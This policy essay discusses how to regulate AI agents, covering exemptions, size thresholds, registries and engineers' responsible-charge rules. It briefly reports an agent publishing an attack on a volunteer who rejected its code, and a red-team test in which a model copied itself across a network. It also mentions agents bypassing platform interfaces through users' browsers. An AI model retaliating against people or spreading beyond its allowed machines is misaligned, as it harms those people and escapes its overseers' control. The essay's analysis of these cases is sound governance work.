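A student whose agent runs a public account about local politics is in a weaker position. Once the posts identify people, the student falls outside the data protection exemption under *Lindqvist*. If the agent posts a fake video of the mayor, the student would also lose the AI Act's exclusion under the Commission's draft. It is less clear whether ordinary text would have the same effect, though it can also do damage. The agent MJ Rathbun, for example, published an attack on a software volunteer who had rejected its code. But even outside the exclusion, the student would have few duties under the AI Act. Deployers must label deepfakes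 and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, but the duty to label text falls away if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The student therefore has a mild reason to read the posts before they are published, but the Act does not require it.

The hardest case is a nurse who restores lamps and sells them on weekends through an agent that writes the listings, negotiates with buyers and issues refunds. The AI Act sets no number of sales at which a hobby becomes professional. If she were clearing out her attic, she would have a good claim to the exclusion for personal use. Buying lamps every week to resell them looks like a trade, even though she has another job. Her agent deals with strangers in either case. Her status matters little today because selling lamps is not a high-risk use. Under a law that required sign-off for every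 payment an agent makes, it would determine whether she had to approve each refund.

A test based on purpose is also hard to enforce. An authority that sees an agent's messages cannot tell whether its user is pursuing a hobby or a business, and the same agent may do both within an hour. Contact with the public is easier to establish because message recipients, platforms and banks have records of it. A legislature could therefore exempt private users only while their agents cannot publish, trade or approach strangers. The teacher would remain exempt, but the student and the nurse would not. A rise in complaints about businesses running agents on personal subscriptions would be one sign that the exemption was too wide.

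### Colorado's 50-employee exemption

The nurse might still be exempt as a small business. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI systems required deployers to maintain a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact, but it exempted those with fewer than 50 full-time employees from both duties if they met certain conditions, including not training the system on their own data.

The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May the governor signed SB 26-189, usually called SB 189, which replaced the law before it had applied (Proskauer, *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite*), so the exemption was never tested in practice.

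Colorado's new AI law, SB 189, has no exemption for firms with fewer than 50 employees, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026). But Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the law also dropped the risk-management and impact-assessment requirements, which were the main burdens the old exemption had lifted from small firms. Large deployers gained most from this change because they had no exemption before.

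From 1 January 2027, deployers of every size must tell people when they use automated technology to make a consequential decision about them, and explain adverse outcomes. Those affected can ask for inaccurate data to be corrected and, for certain decisions, for meaningful human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and deployers get 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed. This period probably helps small firms most, because they are less likely to have had a lawyer check their notices.

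Whether a firm is covered now depends on what it uses the technology to decide. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* defines consequential decisions as those about an individual's access to, eligibility for or compensation related to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. A letting agency with three employees would have duties if its AI agent ranked prospective tenants, while a retailer with 5,000 employees would have none for an agent that buys stock, however much the agent spends unattended. The letting agency's AI agent could still reject applicants without prior approval, because human review comes afterwards and only on request.

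### Lower fines and revenue thresholds

The deployer duties in Article 26 of the EU's AI Act apply to firms of any size, but the maximum fine is lower for smaller firms. The maximum for breaching these duties is normally €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, it is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €60,000 instead of €15 million.

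This approach keeps the duty in place, so a victim or a business customer can still expect the firm to comply. But it may deter too little when a tiny company does a lot of work through agents. Suppose such a company has one owner, no employees and several hundred agents, and proper oversight would take two people at €40,000 a year each. Ignoring the duty would save the owner €80,000 a year, more than the highest possible fine. An authority would have to fine the company repeatedly or order it to stop.

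Revenue can also determine who has duties at all. Illinois's SB 315 has a revenue threshold for developers. Such a threshold makes more sense for developers than for deployers, because a company with little money is unlikely to be training the most capable models, whereas a deployer's revenue is a poor guide to what its agents can do.

If the ten-person property firm whose agent paid $18,000 to a fraudster manages 400 flats at a rent of $1,500 a month each, $7.2 million of other people's money passes through its accounts each year. At a fee of 8%, its revenue is $576,000. A threshold of $1 million in revenue or 50 employees would exempt the firm, although its agent could misdirect more than twelve times what the firm earns.

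Headcount is also a poor threshold for rules on agents because agents can replace employees. If a rule about unattended agents exempted companies with fewer than 50 employees, a company with 52 could become exempt by replacing three bookkeepers with an agent, even though it would then rely more on agents than before.

### Evidence from France's 50-employee threshold

French labour law provides the best-known evidence of how firms respond to size thresholds. A firm with 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee and report detailed staff information to the labour ministry, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007, mainly the roughly 200,000 in manufacturing. The number of firms fell sharply between 49 and 50 employees. Firms also tended to stay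 just below the threshold, with 12% remaining at exactly 49 employees for two years running, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52.

Their model explains why a manager would stop there. A manager of ability α who employs n workers produces αf(n) and pays each of them a wage w. Up to 49 workers, the profit is

αf(n) − wn.

Above 49 it is

αf(n) − τwn − F,

where τ raises the cost of every worker, including the first 49, and F is a fixed cost. Some managers who would otherwise employ slightly more than 49 people earn more by staying at 49. Garicano and colleagues estimated τ at 1.023, equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour, and found that crossing the line paid only for firms that would then employ about 59 people. The estimated cost at the fiftieth worker was only about a fifth of one average wage, so even a modest jump in cost can produce visible bunching. For the whole economy they put the loss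 at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

However, much of the bunching may have come from firms misreporting their headcount rather than limiting it. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, compared the headcount that firms declared on their tax returns with one calculated from payroll records. The spike at 49 appeared only in the declared figures. The share of firms that declared fewer employees than their payroll records showed rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. The under-reporting looks deliberate, because under-reporting by one employee jumped among firms with 50, under-reporting by two jumped among firms with 51, and so on. Firms risked little by doing this, since the declared headcount did not directly affect their tax and a false figure carried no tax penalty.

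Under-reporting headcount also appears to have helped firms avoid having a works council. The share of firms with one rose from about 25% to 60% once the declared headcount passed 49, but hardly changed at 50 employees in the payroll data, even though the legal duty was based on a headcount much closer to the payroll figure. Unions and employees could often look up only the declared number.

Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting mattered much. They pointed to heavy fines, to 2,190 inspectors in 2009, and to signs that firms actually adjusted, such as longer working hours and higher investment per worker near the threshold. They also obtained similar estimates from payroll data. But if investment per worker is calculated from declared employment, understating headcount would inflate it. Askenazy and colleagues also found that firms that under-reported later grew about as fast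 as the others, which is hard to reconcile with a large effect on growth. Their results make the 3.4% figure doubtful as an estimate of what the threshold cost France.

Either explanation points to a problem with using a headcount threshold in a rule on agents. If firms really stay at 49 employees, the threshold exempts some that would otherwise have grown large enough to be covered. If they only report 49, it exempts firms that should already be covered. The size of the French effect does not apply to agents, because labour duties cost more with each employee, whereas the cost of supervising agents depends on what the agents do. Staying small would also cost less for a firm that can give the extra work to agents. A legislature that still wants a headcount threshold should at least take the number from payroll records, which French firms had to file accurately or face heavy fines.

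Firms can also split to stay under a size threshold. Garicano and colleagues note that a French company could split into two firms with 25 employees each, but would then need separate accounts and would lose some control. They found the same break at 50 employees among stand-alone firms, so splitting cannot explain all of it. A company that runs on agents could probably split more easily, because the new firm might need only a bank account and a copy of the settings. To prevent this, the law would have to count firms under common ownership together.

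### What a threshold should measure

A legislature could instead base the threshold on the number of agents, on the permissions they hold or on the harm they could do.

| Threshold | Fit with the risk | What an authority can observe | How a deployer could get below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount or revenue | Poor | Payroll and tax records | Split the firm, under-report, replace staff with agents |
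| Number of agents | Moderate | Accounts with model companies, but not downloaded models | Count many copies as one agent |
| Permissions | Good | Bank limits, account access, the agent's settings | Spread permissions over several agents or firms |
| Possible harm | Best in principle | Little before an accident, apart from the area of use | Describe the use as harmless |

Basing exemptions on possible harm would fit the law's purpose, but somebody has to estimate that harm in advance, and a deployer who wants an exemption will estimate low. The AI Act avoids individual estimates by listing high-risk areas such as recruitment. This is easier to administer, but it treats a café hiring one waiter like a company screening 10,000 applicants, and it leaves out the invoice agent. The number of agents is a poor measure of possible harm, because one agent with access to a company's bank account can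 do more damage than 200 agents that summarise news.

Agents' permissions are a more practical basis for exemptions. A law could require sign-off only if a deployer's agents can together pay out more than $1,000 a month, publish under someone's name or change other people's records. This rule would have covered the property firm however few people it employed. An inspector could ask to see the settings, though the firm might change them before the visit. Limits enforced by a bank or platform are better evidence, because an outside party keeps the record and the agent cannot exceed them by mistake.

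Deployers would also try to stay just below a threshold based on their agents' permissions, but doing so would reduce risk. A firm that caps its agents' payments at $999 a month limits how much they can lose, whereas keeping headcount at 49 to avoid a rule on agents makes nobody safer. Adding up the permissions of all agents under common ownership would stop a deployer from avoiding the rule by giving twenty agents $999 each.

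An agent's permissions are hard to measure when it controls a browser in which its user is already logged in. It can do almost anything the user can do on those sites, and no list of settings shows its limits. The law could treat such an agent as having every permission of the accounts it can reach. Many ordinary users would then lose the exemption, unless they gave the agent a separate account with fewer rights, which not every website offers.

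A deployer's size could still affect how much paperwork it must produce and how large a fine it can face. The nurse would have to choose between a $1,000 limit on her agent's refunds and approving them herself, which would take her minutes for a few lamps a week.

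## Licensing and registering those who run agents

A law on agents that covers the ten-person property firm could require the firm to get a licence before running its agent, or only to add its name to a register.

### What a licence and a register ask for

A licence requires a test of whether the firm is fit to run the agent. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) mentions a test for developers in a 2024 draft Chinese standard for licensing AI models, under which a model has to correctly answer a set percentage of questions from a standard bank. A test for deployers is harder to design, because an agent that is safe with a $500 payment limit may not be safe with a $20,000 limit, and the firm can change the limit the day after the test.

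A register costs the state much less than licensing because it needs only details such as the firm's name and address and what the agent does. Suppose 100,000 firms run agents and an official needs ten hours to examine each one. A licensing office would need a million hours, or a year's work from about 600 examiners, before all the firms could start. A registry could accept all the forms automatically and examine one firm in a hundred, which would take about six people. But a careless firm would register as easily as a careful one, and customers might mistake the entry for official approval.

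A firm that loses its licence can no longer legally run agents. Removing a firm from a register has the same effect only if the law forbids unregistered firms to run agents; otherwise, the authority just loses information about the firm. With such a ban, registration works like a licence that every firm receives at first and can lose later. Hadfield notes that states already use registers of lawyers, doctors and securities brokers this way, punishing rule-breakers by ending their right to practise.

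The EU's AI Act relies on registration, mostly by providers. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) explain that providers must register themselves and any system meant for an Annex III area in an EU database before the system goes on the market, even if they have concluded that it is not high-risk. Among deployers, only public authorities have to register, so a private employer that uses a recruitment agent as sold does not. The database also leaves out agents that fall outside Annex III, which Blycha and colleagues think are probably the majority.

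### Finding the defendant

Hadfield's case for registering agents starts with the courts. To enforce a contract that an agent made, a supplier must know whom to serve with legal papers. That is presumably the user who sent the agent out, but the supplier may not know who that is. In mid-2025 this was rarely a problem, because agents such as OpenAI's Operator could not complete a purchase until the user entered a name and card details. An agent that works alone for several days makes purchases without the user entering those details.

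States have long required companies to file an address and name somebody to receive legal papers before doing business, so that a claimant does not have to track down the shareholders. Hadfield wants the law to link every agent to an accountable person or business in the same way. The link would be needed whether the legislature made the user or the developer liable, and even if the law one day let agents own property and be sued. She considers that change reasonably likely if agents become as capable as their makers intend.

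To enforce registration, Hadfield would require anyone doing business with an agent to verify that it is registered. Employers similarly face penalties today if they fail to check that a new worker may work in the country, as do banks if they fail to check that a business is properly registered. An unregistered agent would then find few trading partners, and the authority could cut a dangerous agent off from commerce by revoking its registration, which she calls an "off-switch". In the property firm's case, the bank would look up the agent before each transfer, and payments would stop soon after the authority suspended its registration.

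The switch works only where somebody has to agree to a transaction, so it would not stop an agent from posting abuse or breaking into a router. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own proposal, under which software would check each consequential act against the authority recorded for a registered agent. They cite a test by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight machines in a network in four of five trials, although the researchers had made the break-in trivially easy. A register would not have protected those machines, but it could obstruct the copies later if they tried to buy computing power or sell their work to somebody who checked the register.

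Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a milder design that came out of a workshop in August 2026 with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and elsewhere. A deployer would register its agent with a third-party registry, which would issue a pseudonymous identifier. As with a car's number plate, a stranger could learn little from the identifier, but the registry could trace it to a legally responsible person. A separate profile would list the agent's models and the tests run on them, the person or company the agent acts for, what it may do, and who approved those permissions. Someone dealing with the agent could ignore this information, confirm only that the identifier exists, or ask for particular details before a large transfer.

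This design would spare the retired teacher from giving her name to every shop her agent visits, and it could start without new legislation. But because checking is optional, the off-switch would depend on each trading partner choosing to check, and a fraudster could deal only with people who don't. Hadfield herself also notes that a private scheme can manage relations only among its members and the parties to a transaction, so the landlord whose $18,000 went to a fraudster might get no help from it. She concludes that protecting third parties requires a public register.

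Neither design has become law. Hadfield found no registration regime specific to AI in the United States, though she noted that China has registers for algorithms and chatbots.

### Legal protection as a reward

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a three-tier register that would use incentives to attract deployers. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would also record the agent's function, the responsible deployer, the data it may access and how autonomous it is, and would give the deployer legal protections in return. For full registration, the deployer would also have to post a surety bond, which is money set aside to pay claims, and adopt a contract for resolving disputes that both people and software can read.

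Werbach's registration proposal is modelled on corporate law, where owners normally lose no more than they invested, but courts can remove that limit if owners abuse it. He expects the recorded information to make an insurance market possible, and insurers and registrants to sustain the system without government mandates. He would keep the records on a blockchain, but Blycha and colleagues point out that an ordinary register with an accountable registrar and digital signatures can be just as hard to alter.

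Limiting liability as a reward for registering would mainly attract deployers whom victims could already find and sue. Suppose a registered deployer's liability stopped at a $50,000 bond. This would benefit the property firm, since about $600,000 of landlords' rent passes through its accounts each month. If the agent misdirected a whole month's rent, the landlords could collect only $50,000 and would lose any claim to the firm's other assets. The consultant whose company has $5,000 in the bank would gain almost nothing, because nobody could collect more than $5,000 from the company anyway, and it might be unable to afford the bond. Judgment-proof deployers would therefore have little reason to register unless customers refused to deal with unregistered deployers.

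Werbach's scheme is still an academic proposal. Legislatures would have to decide how much protection to give, and a low limit could leave victims worse off than if there were no register.

### Companies run by agents

Several proposals would go further and register a company that an agent runs. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, by Arbel and colleagues on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, proposes an "A-corp" that humans would own and AI agents would run. The owners would have to disclose their identities, and a public record would show any change of ownership. The state would issue the company a secure digital key that its agents could use to identify themselves and use its assets.

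The key is meant to work because agents need resources, above all computing power, whatever their goals. If those resources belong to a registered company, a court can seize them. The agent that holds the key therefore has a reason to restrict the agents it recruits, because the company could lose everything if one acted recklessly. A company whose agents worked against one another would run out of money, so the companies that survived would have coherent goals. But a company that profits from fraud can also have coherent goals, so this process would favour lawful companies only if courts regularly caught the unlawful ones.

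Arbel and colleagues believe customers would demand the new form because they would want to know that an agent had authority to trade, that its company was solvent and that they could sue someone. This argument is weaker when the agent has a known deployer. The roofer can already contract with the property firm and sue it for an unpaid bill. Customer demand also does little to protect strangers, who cannot choose a solvent company before its agent injures them. The plan would also need some compulsion, including a public registry, mandatory registration in fields such as finance and healthcare, and identity checks on owners.

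Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill for "Automated Companies" on 29 May 2026, and in August Hadfield and colleagues described it as still under consideration. Such a company would have to declare its automation in its charter, carry the word "Automatizada" in its name, and pay from its assets for harm its agents cause. Arbel and colleagues object that the bill requires neither digital keys nor disclosure of the owners, so a victim may be unable to find out which company's agent caused the harm. The historian Yuval Noah Harari opposes automated companies altogether, warning that company status would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents are entering those systems anyway and that registration would at least tie them to names and assets the law can reach. This supports registering agents, but a law could register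 an agent under its deployer's name without giving it a company.

A proposal in Delaware, where more than a million businesses are registered, amounts to a licence. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, describe an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, whose daily affairs an agent would manage. Its single member, either a person or another entity, would have to keep it adequately funded, and the AIC would keep a log of its activities. In return, the member would not owe the AIC's debts, unless the member underfunded it or used it for fraud or a wilful violation of the law.

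A committee would decide which AICs to admit to a supervised trial. Each would have to tell its trading partners that it was a test entity without the state's endorsement, when the test would end, and how to complain. Officials could suspend an AIC, revoke its authorisation or ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to dissolve it. Banking would be excluded, and the programme would end after 30 months. The plan was still a proposal when it was published in July 2026.

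Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, would sit on the admission committee, while John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out this overlap and notes that Norm Ai sells AI compliance software. The committee would also include the chief justice of the Delaware Supreme Court. That court hears appeals from the Court of Chancery, so it could have to review the dissolution of a company that its chief justice had helped to admit.

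Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say that autonomous commerce will move offshore if the United States offers it no accountable home. But deployers who dislike supervision would not have to move. Nay argued in 2023 that the laws of several states do not clearly prevent an agent from running a company, so these deployers could form an ordinary company and avoid the committee. The trial could still teach Delaware something about how such companies behave, but careful applicants would probably be overrepresented, so their record would be a poor guide to how other deployers would behave.

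### Senator Warner's register for consumer agents

The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft of a US Senate bill published in June, would require an AI agent's provider to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before using the interface that large platforms would have to provide for agents. Through this interface, an agent could shop, manage content or change account settings for the user who appointed it, on the same terms as the user. The draft defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

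"Provider" here means any entity that operates or offers such an agent, including a user who operates one for herself. If the nurse who sells restored lamps rents an agent from a vendor, the vendor would presumably register. If she builds and runs her own, she would have to register, since the draft doesn't exempt individuals. The draft requires her agent to protect data, follow the user's directions, avoid foreseeable harm to the user, and keep real-time records of its actions. No contract could waive these duties. A provider that broke them could lose its registration, and each affected user would count as a separate violation when fines are calculated.

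The FTC could let providers register by attesting to their own compliance. The FTC or an approved certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration, but the draft leaves unclear whether the agent may operate in the meantime. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) describes the result as a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents", a stronger claim than a self-attestation can support. A certificate would create a rebuttable presumption that the provider was complying. The certifier could not earn most of its revenue from any single provider or platform, but it could still depend on the industry as a whole for its fees. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, adds that checking whether an agent has stayed faithful to its user is a very hard technical problem, and that even cooperative providers may be unable to control their agents completely.

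This plan gives providers a good reason to register, because they would gain a right of access that platforms now often refuse, and platforms could turn away the unregistered. But Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill does not address agents that bypass the interface by controlling a user's own browser and appearing to the platform as the user. Perplexity's Comet works much like this, and the Ninth Circuit's August ruling made that route safer, at least under the hacking statute and on the facts of that case. If enough agents used browsers, the FTC's register could cover only the agents that had chosen to identify themselves.

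The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, which Senator Warner introduced on 21 July as S. 5051, is pending before the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill would place few limits on agents operating unattended. An agent would have to follow the user's wishes and record what it did, but nobody would have to approve a purchase first. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill also does not allocate losses when an agent exceeds its authority.

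### What makes people register

Founders register companies mainly because the state then lets them contract in the company's name and limits what they can lose. By contrast, as Blycha and colleagues note, a vehicle may not use a public road until it is registered, and any police officer can see that a number plate is missing. Agents have no such visible sign, so a message from an unregistered agent can look exactly like one from a person.

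A fine for failing to register would therefore have to deter people who are hard to find. Let c be what a deployer saves by not registering, F the fine and p the yearly chance of getting caught. The fine deters a deployer who cares only about money if

pF > c.

If registration costs $200 a year in time and fees and the fine is $5,000, the yearly chance of being caught must exceed 4% for the expected fine to be more than the cost of registering. With 500,000 unregistered deployers, the authority would have to catch more than 20,000 of them a year. A higher fine would reduce that number in theory, but not for people who could never pay it.

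The duty to check registration is easier to put on banks, payment companies and large platforms, as Hadfield's approach would allow. There are few of them, the authority knows where to find them, and they can pay fines. They also see every payment, while an inspector sees only a sample. Legal benefits could encourage registration, but the register should not depend on these benefits, because they appeal least to deployers with nothing to lose.

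Even this arrangement would miss agents that use a person's own login. A bank could look for suspicious patterns, such as forty invoices paid in a minute at three in the morning, but it would sometimes block a human bookkeeper. Hadfield and colleagues warn that identity systems can burden people by making them prove they are not agents. The authority could test the arrangement by sending unregistered agents to a sample of banks and platforms and counting how many let them through. It could also track how often the register identifies the deployer after a reported incident. If most incidents still could not be traced to a deployer, the register would be failing even if it grew every year.

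Desai and Riedl (2026) doubt that rules made for human agents are the best way to control software. They argue that ordinary software engineering, in which a server limits what connecting programs can do, can deal with several of the problems in different and arguably stronger ways. For example, a bank's server can block every transfer above $500 without knowing whether the agent is registered. But if a smaller rent payment went astray, the landlord would still need to know who runs the agent, so registration and server limits are useful together.

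Blycha and colleagues argue for starting registration early, because a later law would have to bring in every agent already deployed without it. For most deployers, a cheap register that banks and platforms check seems better than a licence. A licence may be worth its cost for a few thousand firms whose agents control large amounts of other people's money, since an authority could examine that many properly.

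However, registering a name and address would not make anyone read an invoice. If the entry also stated the agent's payment limit, inspectors could start with firms that had declared high limits, such as $20,000. The bank could also enforce the limit. If an agent registered with a $500 limit tried to pay $18,000, the bank could hold the payment until someone at the firm confirmed it.

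## Engineers' responsible charge rules as a model for supervising agents

When an AI agent asks someone to confirm an $18,000 payment on a landlord's behalf, that person protects the landlord only if they know enough about the invoice to refuse it. American states require more of engineers, who must normally have directed the work behind any building plans they approve and can lose the right to practise for approving plans without doing so. Engineers call this "responsible charge", and a legislature could require something similar of people who supervise agents.

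### What an engineer's seal means

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the licensing boards of the US states and territories, publishes the *Model Law* (2023), a template for state laws. The *Model Law* defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work. It prohibits practising engineering without a licence unless an exemption applies. Each licence belongs to one person, who cannot transfer it.

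Engineers put a personal seal (a stamp or digital mark) on the documents they are responsible for. The Missouri Revised Statutes (2005), under *Personal seal, how used, effect of*, require engineers to seal all final documents prepared by them or under their immediate personal supervision, and hold them personally responsible for the contents. The *Model Law* describes a seal only as a symbol, image or list of information. One of NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) would add that the seal represents that the engineer is in responsible control of the document.

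States define responsible charge differently. According to the *Responsible Charge Rule Amendment* (2024) from North Carolina's licensing board, NCBELS, an engineer must have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it. The amendment also removed the word "employee", so the rule no longer assumes that the engineer employs the people who do the work. New Jersey's *N.J. Admin. Code § 13:40-9.1* requires regular and effective supervision of subordinates, and records showing that it took place. *Section 6703* of California's Business and Professions Code requires independent control and direction but expressly excludes financial liability, whereas the Alabama Administrative Code includes legal responsibility for the work. A legislature that applied the term to AI agents would have to decide whether it meant a duty to supervise, a duty to answer for the result, or both.

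The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body, interprets "responsible charge" strictly. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* requires the engineer to take an active part from conception to completion, and reviewing drawings that others have finished is not enough.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City had three suspended walkways, with the fourth-floor walkway directly above the second-floor one. In the original design, six steel rods ran from the roof down through both, and each walkway hung from the rods separately. The steel fabricator, Havens Steel Company, had trouble making this and proposed two sets of rods, one to hang the fourth-floor walkway from the roof and another to hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one. The fourth-floor connections would then carry both walkways, which doubled their load.

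The Missouri Court of Appeals (1988), in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*, describes how the engineers allowed this. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer at G.C.E., approved the change without making the necessary calculations. When a technician asked about it, Duncan replied that two rods were "basically the same as the one rod concept". His superior, Jack Gillum, had sealed the structural drawings without reviewing the one that showed the connections or checking that someone else had. The drawings left out load information but looked like a finished design, so Havens worked from them. Duncan later said he had expected Havens to design the connections.

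G.C.E. had other chances to find the mistake. STRUCTURE magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* notes that the firm's own policy required a closer check of connections whose failure would bring down the structure, but only a technician checked them, and only for sizes and materials. During construction the atrium roof collapsed because of poor workmanship, and the owner paid G.C.E. to recheck the design of the whole atrium. The firm reported that the walkways were satisfactory, although it had checked only the roof steel.

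On 17 July 1981, about a year after the hotel was finished, the two walkways, weighing about 64 tonnes together, fell into a lobby with between 1,500 and 2,000 people in it. They killed 114 people and injured at least 186. Investigators from the National Bureau of Standards found that the connections in the original design had 60% of the capacity the building code required, and the connections as built had only 31%.

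Missouri's licensing board filed its complaint in February 1984. After 27 days of hearings, an administrative commission found both engineers grossly negligent, and the board revoked their certificates and the firm's. Gillum argued that he could not accept responsibility for drawings by the fabricator's staff because he had no authority to direct them. The engineers also argued that it was customary to leave such connections to the fabricator. The appeal court rejected both arguments. It held that under Missouri law, an engineer who seals any plans is responsible for the whole engineering project unless he disclaims particular documents in writing, and that this duty is "non-delegable". The court upheld all three revocations, but struck out one finding against Gillum because the board had not charged him with it.

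The seal made it much easier to hold somebody responsible. The board did not have to settle whether Duncan or Havens should have designed the connection, the kind of dispute that would follow an accident with a layered agent product. Nor did it have to prove that a particular omission caused the collapse. The court said the engineers were subject to discipline whether or not anything fell, and noted that the third walkway, which stayed up, also had a high probability of failing during the building's life.

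But the seal did not ensure that anyone checked the connection. Gillum sealed the drawings although he knew he could lose his licence. His seal may have given Havens more confidence in drawings that nobody had properly reviewed. The revocations came years after the deaths, and professional discipline does not compensate victims. One disaster cannot show how many others the rule has prevented, since a mistake that an engineer catches before sealing rarely leads to a court case.

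### Sealing plans that someone else drew

Plan stamping means sealing plans that the engineer neither prepared nor supervised. The Missouri law that applied to the Hyatt made plan stamping a misdemeanour. *Engineering Ethics in Texas*, from PDH-Pro, a company that trains engineers, lists improper use of the seal among the most common violations in Texas disciplinary cases from 2024 and 2025.

Bruce Bird, another Missouri engineer, sealed plans by an architect with whom he had no working relationship, whereas Gillum was at least the superior of the man who did the work. A builder had hired the architect in 2001 to design a warehouse and office. When the city asked for changes, the architect made them, billed a further $17,000 and refused to seal the plans until the builder paid. The builder then went to Bird, who did the structural calculations, recalculated the storm drainage, revised the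 roof, moved a doorway and sealed every page. Nobody claimed that the result was substandard, but the board objected that Bird had not supervised the architect. It suspended his licence for three years, to be followed by a year of probation.

The Supreme Court of Missouri (2008), in *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent, v. Missouri Board of Architects*, unanimously reversed this. A regulation required engineers to supervise each step of work that others prepared for them, but the court held that this applied to work by unlicensed subordinates, not by another licensed professional. Bird had thoroughly reviewed the whole set of plans and accepted responsibility for it, as the statute required. The court read the Hyatt case as a failure to review and check rather than a failure to supervise.

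On this reasoning, an agent is like a draftsman, not the architect, because it has no licence. An engineer would have to direct the agent's work as it happened, and checking the finished plans, however carefully, would not be enough.

The court also warned that licensing exists to protect the public, not licence holders. It noted that the complaint against Bird appeared to be part of the architect's dispute over his fee. Licensed agent supervisors could use complaints in the same way, for example against a cheaper competitor.

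### The industrial exemption

Many American engineers never need a licence because of the industrial exemption, which covers those who work for a manufacturer on its own products. Missouri's version covered full-time employees whose engineering related to making, selling or installing their employer's products. The Missouri Court of Appeals thought it would apply to Havens's staff, so the board probably could not have disciplined them even if they had designed the fatal connection. The court treated this as a reason to hold the sealing engineer responsible for everything. It found it inconceivable that the legislature meant to excuse licensed engineers from responsibility for decisions made by people outside the licensing system.

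The exemption greatly limits responsible charge, because a manufacturer's employees can design a machine that ends up in thousands of homes without any of them holding a licence. The rule works for buildings because cities require sealed plans before construction starts.

An equivalent exemption for agents would cover firms that run them for their own business. It would exempt a retailer whose agent spends millions on stock, while a consultant who runs the same invoice agent for forty clients would need a licence. Basing the exemption on the agents' permissions would avoid this.

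NSPE, by contrast, wants people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety to meet the standards of engineering licensure. That would apparently include employees who need no licence today. NSPE represents licensed engineers, who could gain work from such a rule, so the Missouri court's warning is relevant here too.

### Sealing work produced with AI

Engineering bodies mostly treat AI as a tool whose user remains responsible for the result. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors says its statutes and rules do not directly ban AI software. NCEES (2025) adopted a position statement on the responsible use of AI in engineering and surveying.

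The most detailed guidance comes from NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, in a case titled *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An environmental engineer had always relied on a mentor, since retired, to check drafts. The engineer used AI software to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant, and a new AI drafting tool to produce plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The engineer checked the report against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

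The ethics board accepted that the report had stayed under the engineer's direction and control, but faulted the engineer for giving the client's private information to the software without permission and for leaving out citations. The more serious failure was sealing the plans without having maintained responsible charge over them. The board said an engineer should treat AI like an intern by setting guidelines and constraints, questioning its work, and accepting that work only after understanding it. The board found no duty to tell the client about the software unless the contract required it, but favoured disclosure when AI plays a large part.

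The opinion repeats NSPE's definition, under which reviewing finished documents does not amount to responsible charge, yet it approves of a report that software drafted and the engineer checked afterwards. These positions are consistent if earlier involvement counts, since the engineer had observed the site for over a year, supplied the data and refined the prompts. But the opinion does not say how much involvement is enough, and a few prompts would be a weak basis for sealing a bridge design. A state board could also take a different view, because the opinion interprets a professional code.

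A Missouri rule that came too late for Bird's case suggests a firmer standard. An engineer who takes over an unavailable colleague's work must perform all the professional services, including calculations and building code research, but need not redo the drafting. If states applied this rule to AI, an engineer could keep the software's drawings but would have to redo its calculations.

According to NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026), many state boards have seen more cases of alleged sealing fraud. Some online brokers deliver work with seals copied from real engineers or invented. An NCEES committee proposed clearer definitions but acknowledged that these would not solve the problem. It also heard a proposal to replace seals with digital authentication like that used in banking. A law on agents should probably require such authentication from the start, because a name typed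 into an approval box is even easier to fake than a seal.

### What an agent's supervisor would lack

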